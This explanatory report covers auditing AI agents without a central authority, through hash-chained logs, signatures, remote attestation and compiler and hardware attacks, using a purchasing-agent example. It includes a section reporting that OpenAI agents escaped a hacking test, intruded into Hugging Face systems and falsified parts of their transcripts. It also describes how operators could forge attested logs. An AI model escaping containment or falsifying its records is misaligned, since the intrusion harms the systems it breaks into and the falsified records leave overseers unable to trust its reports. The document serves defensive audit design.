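# Decentralised audit of AI agents and the chain-of-trust problem

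## What it means to audit an AI agent without a central authority

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that takes actions through tools with little step-by-step human direction. It may search databases, send emails or pay invoices, and a long task can involve thousands of these actions. Auditing an agent means establishing afterwards what it did, on whose authority, and whether it followed its instructions. The auditor, meaning anyone who checks the agent's history without having been present, works almost entirely from records. Decentralised audit is the attempt to do this when the people concerned do not trust any single authority to keep or judge the records.

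An agent's owner is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts, and its operator controls the machines on which it runs. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop is both, but in commercial services the owner and operator are often different parties. The harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the agent's log.

Suppose a hosting firm runs a purchasing agent for a buyer. In one day the agent takes 1,000 actions, including reading prices from a price feed, negotiating with a supplier's agent and instructing a bank to pay. The buyer then disputes a payment of 4,800 euros, saying the agent had no authority to make it. The hosting firm answers that the agent followed its instructions. The bank can show when the money left the account, but it has no record of what the price feed returned a minute earlier, what the supplier's agent had offered,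 or whether anyone approved the purchase. Only the harness's log covers all of these events, and it is stored on the machines of the hosting firm, which may owe the buyer 4,800 euros if the log shows that the payment was unauthorised.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that common monitoring tools for agents are built for logs that can change and a single party that both produces and reads them. These tools suit an operator who wants to find a fault, but they serve a buyer poorly when the operator has a reason to alter the logs or an intruder has taken over the operator's machines. Brian Kuan, who wrote an open-source logging package for agents, similarly says in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that a vendor that hands over its own logs and asks for trust "breaks the oldest rule in assurance".

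### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns any input, from one word to a whole database, into 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing 4,800 to 480 in a payment record gives a completely different one. An auditor who noted the hash on Monday can recompute it on Friday to check whether the record has changed. A log can also chain its entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before, so the latest hash (the log head) depends on every entry so far. But anyone can compute a hash, so if nobody else kept the old log head, the hosting firm can alter the payment entry, recompute every later hash and present a consistent log.

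A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the private key with the message, usually with its hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message and the public key. If the bank signs a payment confirmation, the hosting firm cannot forge another for a different amount, and the bank will find it hard to deny issuing the original. The auditor learns that someone with the bank's private key signed exactly these data, but not whether the signer told the truth or had stolen the key. The auditor also needs a reason from outside the signature to believe that the public key belongs to the bank. For software, the usual starting point is an attestation, a signed statement of what a machine is running.

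### Four questions about a record

The auditor of the 4,800-euro payment needs to know whether anyone has changed the log entry since the harness wrote it. This is a question of integrity, which the auditor can check against a log head held by another party. Authenticity concerns who wrote the entry, and a signature shows this as long as only one party has had the signing key.

Completeness means that every action in scope has an entry. If the agent took 1,000 actions and the log holds 999 entries, the missing entry may be the one that recorded the supplier's cheaper offer, and hashing or signing the others cannot recover it. Truth is a separate property, which requires each entry to match what happened. A harness can record a price of 48 euros a unit when the feed returned 40, sign the entry and preserve it unaltered for years.

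Financial auditors have long distinguished occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event has a record). *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) takes this distinction from an international auditing standard and applies it to a case constructed for teaching. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat interface, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues the actual permissions, holds no permission for that email. The log entry may be genuine and unaltered, but it establishes only that the interface registered a confirmation under somebody's account. Elsewhere in the case, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. The auditor can detect both discrepancies because there is an independent record,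 written by a party that neither the agent nor its operator controls. In this case other teams in the same firm keep these records, so they are only modestly independent.

Zhao's rule for verdicts deliberately makes a claim about all of an agent's actions harder to support than to contradict. A single proven violation contradicts the claim, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one conformed. If the evidence does neither, the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. For example, if the hosting firm claims that the buyer approved every payment, one unapproved payment refutes the claim. A log full of approved payments does not establish it until something else, such as the bank's statement, rules out payments missing from the log.

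### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Investigators faced these questions on a large scale in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reports that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events to work from and did not know which model was behind them. The company used language models to reconstruct the timeline, and had to run an openly available one on its own machines because commercial providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands.

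Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline at the end of the month. In its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the company counts about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July "that we were able to recover". The agent had taken over a code sandbox at another provider and directed the intrusion from there. During the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved "some of the agent logs" from that sandbox, then matched them against its own platform's logs. Because it had only some of the agent's logs, 17,600 is a minimum, and Hugging Face could not say how many actions were missing.

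The agents turned out to be OpenAI's, and had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page post-mortem, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis. The outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, all of which Hugging Face lacked. They found that roughly 700 agents took part and seemed mainly to want to understand the program that scored them, whereas Hugging Face had written of "the agent" and believed that it wanted to steal the test's solutions.

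Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI for access throughout. The company set the dates in scope, supplied the transcripts and could redact any non-public information. After their first visit, the investigators returned twice because they had noted gaps in their data, the last time for a fuller set of transcripts. Their data still missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, describe the company as very forthcoming, and state that it made no important redactions beyond those they note. These facts support the credibility of this investigation, but they would not help an auditor whose subject was less willing to cooperate.

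### Four jobs, and who does them

An audit involves four jobs: writing the record, storing and ordering it, vouching for the root of trust, and judging the result. The root of trust is the key or component that a check relies on and cannot itself verify. An audit is decentralised to the extent that no one party does all four jobs or can overrule the rest. By this measure the investigation at OpenAI was decentralised in its judging and, for the transcripts, in little else. Nor does a blockchain make an audit decentralised by itself, since it mostly changes who stores and orders the record. For the purchasing agent, three arrangements might look like this:

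| Arrangement | Writing | Storing and ordering | Vouching for the root of trust | Judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's own log | The hosting firm's harness | The hosting firm | The hosting firm | The hosting firm, or an auditor it picks |
| Log held by a regulator or cloud provider | The hosting firm's harness | The regulator or cloud provider | The regulator or cloud provider | The regulator, or an auditor it accepts |
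| Log checked by several independent parties | The harness; the bank, supplier and price feed for their own dealings | The hosting firm, with outside parties holding log heads | More than one party, such as a chip maker and the bank | Several reviewers, none of whom can overrule the others |

A hosting firm that keeps its own log can find faults quickly and cheaply, but the buyer has to take the firm's word. If a regulator or cloud provider holds the log instead, the firm cannot rewrite past entries, but it can still choose which new ones to submit. A cloud provider that also runs the machines is itself an operator, so it is not an independent custodian. If the bank and the supplier keep their own records, and a witness (an independent party that signs or stores log heads) holds the day's log head, the firm cannot hide the 4,800-euro payment without the bank's help. It could still omit a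 step that involved no outside party, such as an internal warning that the price looked wrong.

A central auditor is often the better choice. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash-chained log on storage that nobody can overwrite to be enough within one organisation. Where two firms have agreed on an auditor beforehand, a shared public log or a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper than a blockchain. They reserve anchoring on a public blockchain for parties who never agreed on a neutral intermediary. Anchoring means publishing log heads on the blockchain so that the operator cannot change them. They measured a fee of $2.30 per 100,000 events with one log head for every 100 events, or about two cents for the purchasing agent's whole day. The main expense is getting the bank, the supplier and the witnesses to keep compatible records, and preserving the evidence, which the blockchain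 does not hold. For a single dispute over 4,800 euros, an accountant whom both sides accept, and who can obtain the bank's records, will probably cost less.

Public authorities also have powers of compulsion that no group of volunteer witnesses has. An amending regulation of July 2026, as published on EUR-Lex, lets the European Commission's AI Office enter a company's premises, copy its records, order it to retain data and appoint independent outside auditors. Companies can face fines for supplying incomplete or misleading information. However, the AI Office's remit mainly covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems within very large online platforms, so a hosting firm that builds on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority. An order to retain records also cannot recover an entry that the harness never wrote. Decentralised audit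 is worthwhile where the parties have no authority they all accept, or where the evidence may be gone before an inspector can ask for it.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's main legal duty to keep logs comes from *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to technically allow for "the automatic recording of events ...". The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The 2026 amendment postponed the duty to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as biometrics, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Whether the duty applies to an agent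 depends on the agent's use, and it may well not apply to an ordinary purchasing agent.

Article 12 does not solve most of the buyer's problem. It does not require anyone other than the operator to write the logs or hold a copy, and it does not require any test that they are complete. Zhao adds that it does not identify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval. The contents of the logs are also disputed. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual entries (inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors) do not satisfy the article where people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures arise in how people delegate to the systems and oversee them.

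The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, has no legal force but goes further on agents. Its companion report makes auditability one of ten principles: authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during and after a run. It recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes, along with reasoning traces that include rejected plans, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. It also recommends that the firms deploying agents protect the logs and make tampering evident. Bindschaedler and colleagues, by contrast, leave reasoning traces out of their recorder because they vary between models and raise privacy and intellectual-property problems. Where several agents work together, the companion report makes whoever runs the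 coordinating software responsible for keeping the agents' records coherent. For the purchasing agent's own part of the deal, that is the hosting firm.

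## How the first attestation establishes trust

The auditor of the 4,800-euro payment can check every signature in the hosting firm's log against a public key, but the firm supplied that key. The signatures are evidence against the firm only if the matching private key belonged to the harness the buyer had agreed to, and if nobody at the firm could use it to sign anything else. Remote attestation is the usual way to establish both conditions. A machine uses a key that its operator should not be able to extract to sign a statement listing the software it has loaded, and a remote verifier compares that statement with a list of expected software.

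### Measuring software before it runs

The process starts with a private key inside the hardware. In many AMD and Intel server processors, this key supports a trusted execution environment, a protected area that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to that program. An older approach uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that signs measurements but does not shield running programs. In both cases the manufacturer certifies the key, so a verifier can tell the hardware's signatures from those of a software imitation.

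A measurement here is a hash of a program or file. When the hosting firm's server starts, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before handing control to it. The bootloader hashes the operating system before starting it, and the operating system does the same for the harness. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls this layered attestation. Each component is measured before it runs because a tampered program that measured itself could report the hash of the original. This creates a chain of trust, in which each trusted component provides evidence for trusting the next. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer for it. That code and the hardware key are the root of trust.

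Later software could edit an ordinary file of measurements. The machine therefore folds them into a register that software can extend but cannot overwrite until the next restart:

`r_i = H(r_(i-1) || m_i)`

Here `m_i` is the measurement of the i-th component, `H` is the hash function, `||` joins two values end to end, and `r_0` is a fixed starting value. After the bootloader, operating system and harness have been measured, the register holds `r_3 = H(H(H(r_0 || m_1) || m_2) || m_3)`, which depends on all three measurements and their order. If the firm loads an altered harness, the operating system hashes the harness's measurement into the register before the harness runs, so the register then holds a different value, `r'`. The harness can add further values but cannot remove any. To restore the expected `r_3`, it would have to find an `x` for which `H(r' || x) = r_3`, which would take about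 2^256 guesses with SHA-256.

The verifier (whoever checks the result) now sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The machine signs the register and the nonce together and sends them back with the list of individual measurements. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the register from the list, and compares each measurement with the reference values, which are the published hashes of approved versions. Without the nonce, the hosting firm could save a signed response from when the server ran the approved harness and reuse it after switching to another.

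An auditor who arrives on Friday cannot tell whether Monday's statement was fresh unless someone outside the firm sent the nonce on Monday and kept a copy. A trusted timestamp can serve the same purpose if no outsider is present at the start.

### Who fills the roles

RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, sets out a common attestation vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The attester is the device or program that produces evidence about its own state, here the hosting firm's server. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. The verifier appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The buyer is a relying party when deciding whether to give the agent a budget, and so is the bank if it accepts payment instructions only from attested software. RFC 9334 also defines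 a reference value provider, which for the purchasing agent would be the publisher of the harness.

The result can reach the buyer in two ways, which RFC 9334 calls the passport model and the background-check model. In the passport model, the hosting firm's server gets a result from a verifier and shows it to the buyer, the bank and the supplier, so the bank and supplier don't have to handle raw evidence. In the background-check model, the server gives its evidence to the buyer, who forwards it to a verifier. This model suits a dispute better because the buyer can choose the verifier.

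If one party holds several roles, the buyer may learn little from the attestation. If the hosting firm wrote the harness, published its reference hash and ran the verifier, a positive result would show only that the firm's server ran the program the firm had named. The buyer learns much more if an independent reviewer has read the source code, built the program from it and obtained the same hash.

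### Connecting the log to the attested program

A key pair connects the attestation, which covers what the machine had loaded when it signed, to the log, which covers what happened afterwards. Once it is running, the harness generates this key pair inside the protected area and keeps the private key there. It then requests an attestation and places the hash of the public key in a field that attestation formats leave free for a program's own data. The processor signs the measurements, the nonce and the key's hash as one statement. The harness writes this statement and the full public key as the log's first entry, and uses the private key to sign the log heads that follow.

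Suppose the harness left the key's hash out of the attestation. The hosting firm could start the approved harness, let it obtain a genuine attestation with the buyer's nonce, and leave it idle. On an ordinary server, the firm could run an altered harness that omits the supplier's cheaper offer and signs its log with a key the firm made. It could then put the genuine attestation at the top of the altered log. The processor's signature on the attestation and the signatures on the log would all be valid, and nothing would reveal that they came from different programs. If the attestation includes the key's hash, the auditor hashes the public key that verifies the log and finds that the result does not match the hash in the attestation.

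This protection also depends on what the approved harness does with its key. A harness that exported the private key, or signed any entry the firm sent it, would pass the same checks and leave the log open to forgery, so someone has to have read the harness's code to check that it does neither.

Keeping the signing key in ordinary software defeats the purpose of attestation. The documentation of *cMCP*, an open-source gateway that checks agents' tool calls, warns that anyone with a software signing key can reconstruct a valid log after the fact. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance*, which sets test levels for software that governs agents, requires the signing key to stay in the agent's process at its standard level, but an operator with full control of an ordinary machine can read that process's memory. The advanced level is intended for cases where a regulator or counterparty cannot trust the operator.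 Software-only keys do not qualify for it, and it requires proof that the key never left the hardware.

For the purchasing agent, the whole sequence could run like this:

1. On Monday morning the buyer's software sends the hosting firm a nonce and keeps a copy.
2. The firm's server starts. Each component hashes the next, and the harness then hashes the agent's instructions, tools, model and spending policy.
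3. The harness generates a log-signing key. The processor signs the register, the buyer's nonce and the hash of the public key.
4. The buyer's verifier checks the manufacturer's certificate and the reference values. Only then does the buyer release the credentials that let the agent instruct the bank.
5. The harness writes the attestation as the first log entry, and the day's 1,000 actions follow.
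6. On Friday the auditor recomputes the hashes from the disputed payment to the log head and checks the head's signature. The auditor then matches the key to the attestation, and the attestation to the buyer's nonce and the reference values.

The auditor now knows which spending policy the harness had loaded. If that policy required the buyer's approval for payments above 2,000 euros, the log should contain an approval for the 4,800-euro payment. If there is none, the auditor can look for a fault in the harness or a missing log entry, and can rule out that someone loosened the policy before the agent started.

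Confidential computing, which means running work inside trusted execution environments, already normally releases credentials only after a successful check. NVIDIA describes a service that checks a graphics processor's hardware report and the main processor's measurements before the machine receives secrets such as the key to decrypt a model. The check usually happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests.

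### What to measure in an agent

For many programs it is enough to measure the code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on files that the harness reads:

- The harness decides what enters the log, so an altered one could omit entries.
- The system prompt holds the standing instructions that the model receives with every task. A changed prompt could favour one supplier.
- The tool list determines which services the agent can call. A changed list could replace the price feed with a server that the hosting firm controls.
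- The model weights are the numbers that training produced. Different weights may negotiate worse, or respond to a hidden trigger.
- The policy contains the rules that the harness enforces on the agent's calls, such as the limit above which the buyer must approve a payment.

Existing credentials often cover less than this. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish between models, agents and workloads. A hash of its weights can identify a model, while an agent also has a system prompt and a set of tools, and a workload is one running process. Workload certificates are the most mature, but they authenticate the container and not its content. The hosting firm might therefore change the system prompt and keep a valid certificate.

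Some of these files also change while the agent runs. *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, divides the evidence into three layers: the platform, the stored application image, and the state of the running system. MITRE's announcement of the draft, *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, describes attestation at launch as foundational and continuous attestation as still largely undefined. If the purchasing agent's harness fetches a new tool list at noon, Monday morning's statement does not cover it. Before using the list, the harness has to hash it and log the hash.

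An attestation from the hosting firm's server often cannot cover the model at all. Many agents use a model through a company's API, a network interface that lets the harness send text and receive text back. The weights stay on the model company's machines, so the hosting firm's server cannot hash them. It can log the model name that came with each answer, but the company could change the weights and keep the name. To link an answer to particular weights, the auditor would need an attestation from the model company's machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) similarly places outside tools, APIs and storage beyond the attested boundary, or only partly inside it, even where the agent's core runs within it.

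### Attesting a task, an outcome or a session

Designs for attested agents differ in how much activity each signed statement covers. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, which issues a report for each task. Omega hosts many agents inside one protected virtual machine on an AMD processor and runs the model on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with its own protected memory. It has three privilege levels: a small monitor at the top, the software that manages the agents below it, and the agents and the model at the bottom. This separation prevents a compromised agent from rewriting the measurements.

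The AMD processor measures the monitor before the virtual machine starts. The monitor then loads the firmware, which loads the management software, and start-up continues only if each measurement matches a reference value stored in the monitor. The user attests this platform once by sending a nonce, and receives a signed report containing the nonce, the hash of the graphics processor's attestation, and the hash of a fresh public key. The user needs this key to set up an encrypted connection. As with the log-signing key, an impostor cannot substitute another key without invalidating the report.

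Repeating all of this for every task would be slow, so Omega uses what Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. On first use, Omega measures the agent's code, the model and the agent provider's policy, and stores the measurements. When a task ends, it hashes only the user's input, the user's policy and the result, and combines them with the stored measurements and a new nonce. The user also receives the relevant part of a tamper-evident log of tool calls and policy decisions.

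Bodea and colleagues timed attestation over 100 runs. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, and Omega can reuse many of these results. Each task's input and output added about 0.2 seconds, so a separate report for each of the purchasing agent's 1,000 actions would take a little over three minutes a day. Their main tests used a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger files take longer to hash, so a model 50 times the size might need more than ten minutes at start-up unless the machine splits the work.

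The protected hardware also slows tasks down. Each step took 7% longer on average in Omega than in ordinary virtual machines, and 36% longer than in containers, a lighter form of isolation. Both alternatives ran the graphics processor without its confidential mode, and the figures exclude the time spent hashing. Omega was still 5% to 20% faster than running each agent in its own protected virtual machine.

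As part of the case for Omega's security, Bodea and colleagues used software for analysing security protocols to formally prove that if a user accepts a task report, a genuine Omega instance must have computed the result, even when an attacker can read, change or drop every message on the network. The proof assumes that the processors' own attestation works. The tested prototype also lacked the measured start-up and the separation between privilege levels, and the chain of trust depends on both. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the separation would add at most 0.03% to a task's running time, but the complete design has yet to run.

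In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) ties each outcome to the hardware separately. He starts with an action evidence package, a signed record of what an agent did, who authorised it and what resulted. This record may be well formed even if the operator has replaced the model, because the same software stack wrote every field. Sokolov therefore hashes the recorded outcome with a verifier's nonce and includes the hash in a statement that a TPM signs. For the purchasing agent, the TPM would sign a value that depends on both the 4,800-euro payment and the software the server had loaded.

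Sokolov tried this in four cases. With the expected software and a fresh nonce, the verifier accepted the statement. When he changed the measurement that stood for the model, the signature remained valid but the register no longer matched its reference value. An old statement failed against a new nonce, and a forged outcome failed against a genuine statement. Sokolov's verdict reports separately whether the action was authorised and whether the platform passed. He is most interested in the case where an authorised action runs on a platform that failed, because the agent's own record would look clean.

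Sokolov reports a small experiment, without timings, that used a TPM simulated in software, an invented action record and a made-up digest in place of a real model. It shows that the binding works as a protocol but doesn't test it on real hardware. The approach also needs a nonce for every outcome, so a verifier has to be available the whole time the agent is working. A log-signing key needs a verifier only at the start, but every later entry then depends on that key staying secret.

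TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is meant to give such records a common format. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over the specification from OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, helped to develop it. A sample record in *TRACE v0.1* gives the model's name, a hash of its weights, the processor type and its measurement. It also records the policy's hash, whether the software enforced the policy, the sensitivity of the data, the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript. Further fields describe how the software was built and give the verifier's verdict, a link to a public log and the public key bound to the record.

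The sample gives a weights hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose weights Anthropic does not publish. An operator who uses that model through an API could copy such a hash into the record but not compute it. OPAQUE (2026) argues that even for open models, having the weights and controlling the machines does not prove that the approved model ran unmodified.

The software that produces a TRACE record also affects what the record establishes. In the reference implementation, *cMCP*, the agent sends its tool calls through a gateway inside a trusted execution environment. The gateway checks each call against a policy whose hash is in the attestation, logs the decision, and signs a record with a key that stays inside the environment. Siddique (2026), an OPAQUE executive, writes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the records currently cover only this gateway: which tools the agent called,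 the policy decision on each call, and which policy was loaded. For the purchasing agent, that would include the instruction to the bank but not the system prompt or the supplier's handling of an order.

By default the gateway issues one record per session, so a single record might cover the purchasing agent's whole day. According to Siddique, the project has tested its verifier on genuine AMD and Intel evidence from two cloud providers, but not yet on evidence from a TPM. In its automatic mode, *cMCP* falls back to software alone if it finds no suitable hardware, and in an "advisory" mode it logs forbidden calls but lets them through. Even when the signature is valid, an auditor therefore still has to check which hardware and mode are listed in the record.

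The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE within ten weeks. Some may be automated, and the count does not measure how many firms produce or check the records. The foundation's announcement named an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the group from their statements.

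### Starting points without special hardware

Many agents run on machines without a trusted execution environment. The buyer then needs another reason to accept the first key:

| Starting point | What it establishes | What the buyer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Trust on first use | The key is the same one as at first contact | No impostor answered the first time |
| Certificate authority | The key belongs to a named firm or internet domain | The authority checks applicants properly and protects its own key |
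| Signed software release | A file came from a particular publisher | The publisher's accounts and build system are sound, and the operator runs that file |
| Endorsement by several members | Enough existing members vouch for the newcomer | Too few members are careless or dishonest to reach the threshold |
| Hardware attestation | The key belongs to a program with known measurements | The hardware works as its maker claims, and someone has reviewed the program |

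SSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, relies on trust on first use. It stores a server's key at the first connection and warns the user if the key later changes. A buyer could do the same with the hosting firm's log-signing key. This takes almost no effort and exposes a later impostor. But the buyer also sees a warning when the firm replaces its key for a good reason, and needs some other channel to tell whether a change is legitimate.

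A certificate authority takes over the first check. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), a draft for a proposed agent protocol called AGTP, sets out levels of trust for agents and ways to verify their identity. An earlier version, *AGTP-TRUST* (2026), offers three routes to the highest level. The applicant can prove control of an internet domain by placing a given text in the domain's public records, enter the agent's founding record in a public log, or do both. Control of a domain shows who is behind an agent, but not which harness or policy it runs. A public log lets others see the founding record but doesn't guarantee that the record is true.

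Siddique proposes a model in which anyone can produce attested records with open software and a commercial authority may vouch for them. He compares this to web certificates, where anyone can create a key with free tools but browsers rely on particular authorities to vouch for it. He leaves open whether agent developers and their customers want such an authority, and acknowledges that it would bring back some of the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid.

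The signed release of the TRACE package on PyPI, a public repository for Python software, has a page that gives the hash of each file, the source repository, the exact version and the automated process that built it, along with an entry in a public log of signatures. A buyer can check that a downloaded file came from that process, but cannot tell whether the hosting firm runs the same file. Attestation can show whether it does, using the release's hash as the reference value.

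Requiring endorsements from several members avoids dependence on one authority, but the risk of admitting an unsound host can be higher than the threshold suggests. Suppose a purchasing network has seven members and admits a new host when any three endorse it. Each member has a 10% chance of wrongly endorsing an unsound host, independently of the others. Three members picked in advance would have a 0.1% chance of all making this mistake. But if the host can approach all seven, the chance that at least three wrongly endorse it is about 2.6%. If every member relies on the same outside assessor, who is wrong 10% of the time, the risk is 10% however many endorsements the network requires.

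The right starting point depends on whom the buyer distrusts. A certificate or a stored key may be enough to protect against an outsider posing as the hosting firm. Neither limits what the firm can sign, because the firm holds the private key. Endorsements help only to the extent that the members have judged the firm's honesty correctly. Hardware attestation is the only one of the five options that limits what the firm can sign, but it requires the buyer to rely on the chip maker.

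## What the first attestation cannot establish

If all of the auditor's checks succeed on Friday, the auditor can identify the harness that the hosting firm's server loaded on Monday morning. That conclusion still assumes that the chip maker and the tools that built the harness can be trusted, and that nobody has extracted the processor's key. It also covers only the program loaded at start-up, while the buyer wants to know why an agent paid 4,800 euros later that day.

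### The chip maker at the end of the chain

The manufacturer that certifies the processor's key signs its own root certificate, so the verifier's checking stops there. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, trace this chain on Intel's processors: two small Intel programs produce and certify the attestation key, and an Intel service certifies the processor. An audit meant to avoid a central authority therefore still depends on one. Intel could certify a key for a machine that doesn't exist, a government could order it to, or an intruder could steal the root key. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) likewise treats trust in the hardware maker as a problem that better protocols do not solve.

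A buyer could require roots from several makers. The agent's tool calls could pass through a gateway on an Intel machine and another on an AMD machine, each with its own attested log. Otsuka and colleagues describe CrossGuard, which lets protected programs on the two makers' hardware attest to each other. The benefit depends on whether the buyer demands both attestations or accepts either. If each maker's root has an independent 5% chance of failing, the check fails 0.25% of the time (0.05²) when the buyer demands both and 9.75% of the time when the buyer accepts either, which is worse than relying on one maker. The failures may not be independent, since one of the physical attacks of 2025 worked against both Intel and AMD.

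Reproducible builds reduce reliance on the harness's publisher. In a reproducible build, the same source code always yields the same file, byte for byte, so any reviewer can rebuild the file and check the attested measurement. The check requires public source for every measured component. Rezabek and colleagues note that Microsoft's Azure cloud once ran a closed component, which outsiders could not rebuild, beneath its customers' protected virtual machines. For firms that keep their code secret, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a builder and an auditor that run inside trusted execution environments and certify the result. The buyer then doesn't need the source, but relies on protected hardware for the build and audit as well as for the running harness.

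If verifiers accept only measurements that the publisher has entered in a public log, the publisher can't secretly prepare a special version of the harness for one buyer. Chip makers could log their certificates for the same reason. This works only if somebody watches the log, and it doesn't protect against a thief who uses a genuine key to sign a false attestation that lists only approved measurements.

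After all three replies, the buyer still trusts at least one manufacturer. That is probably acceptable in a dispute over 4,800 euros, because neither Intel nor AMD gains from the outcome. It would be harder to accept if the auditor were examining an agent run by a chip maker, or by a government with power over one.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Reproducible builds assume that no one has tampered with the compiler, the program that turns source code into a file the processor can run. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, challenged this assumption in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which described a C compiler altered in two ways. When compiling the Unix login program, it added a hidden password. When compiling its own source, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source. Readers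 would find nothing wrong with the source, but recompiling it with the existing compiler would produce another altered one.

An attacker who did this to the harness's compiler could make the harness skip log entries about a rival supplier's offers. A reviewer who read the harness's source and compiled it with the same compiler would get the published hash. The attested measurement would also match that hash, but the log would still omit the offers.

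David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. It tests a suspect compiler with a second, unrelated one. Let `A` be the suspect compiler's program file, `s` its source code and `T` the second compiler:

`c1 = T(s)`

`c2 = c1(s)`

First, `T` compiles the source `s`. The result, `c1`, differs from `A` because `T` generates different machine code, but it should behave as `s` prescribes. Then `c1` compiles `s` to produce `c2`. Compilers that behave identically produce identical files from the same input, so if `A` is unaltered and originally came from compiling `s` with itself, `c2` will match `A` exactly. A hidden alteration in `A` will appear as a difference between the two files. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, using Intel's compiler as `T`.

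The second compiler doesn't have to be free of faults, or even of malicious code, as long as it compiles `s` correctly. An attacker would have to subvert both compilers in compatible ways, which is much harder than subverting one. The method also works only if compilation gives the same output every time and the computer running the test reports the comparison accurately. A match establishes only that `A` corresponds to `s`, so someone still has to check `s` for malicious code.

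For an agent, this covers the harness but not the model, because the model's weights have no readable source for a reviewer to compare them with. Thompson also warned that an attacker could plant the same kind of alteration at a lower level, even in a processor's microcode, where a second compiler on the same machine might not reveal it.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. All three need physical access to the server, but the equipment is cheap. KU Leuven, which led the Battering RAM research, puts the cost of that attack at under 50 euros, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* puts TEE.fail at under $1,000. A news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires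 control of the operating system. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that possible attackers include rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police, and people who handle memory modules before delivery. A hosting firm that owns its servers routinely has the necessary access.

Battering RAM and WireTap affected servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can also extract the keys that sign attestations from the current protected virtual machines of both Intel and AMD. This also undermines attestation of NVIDIA's graphics processors, which relies on those virtual machines. With a stolen key, the hosting firm could run an altered harness on an ordinary machine and sign a statement that the harness was the approved one. The statement could contain the buyer's nonce and the hash of a log-signing key that the firm controls, and every check on Friday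 would succeed.

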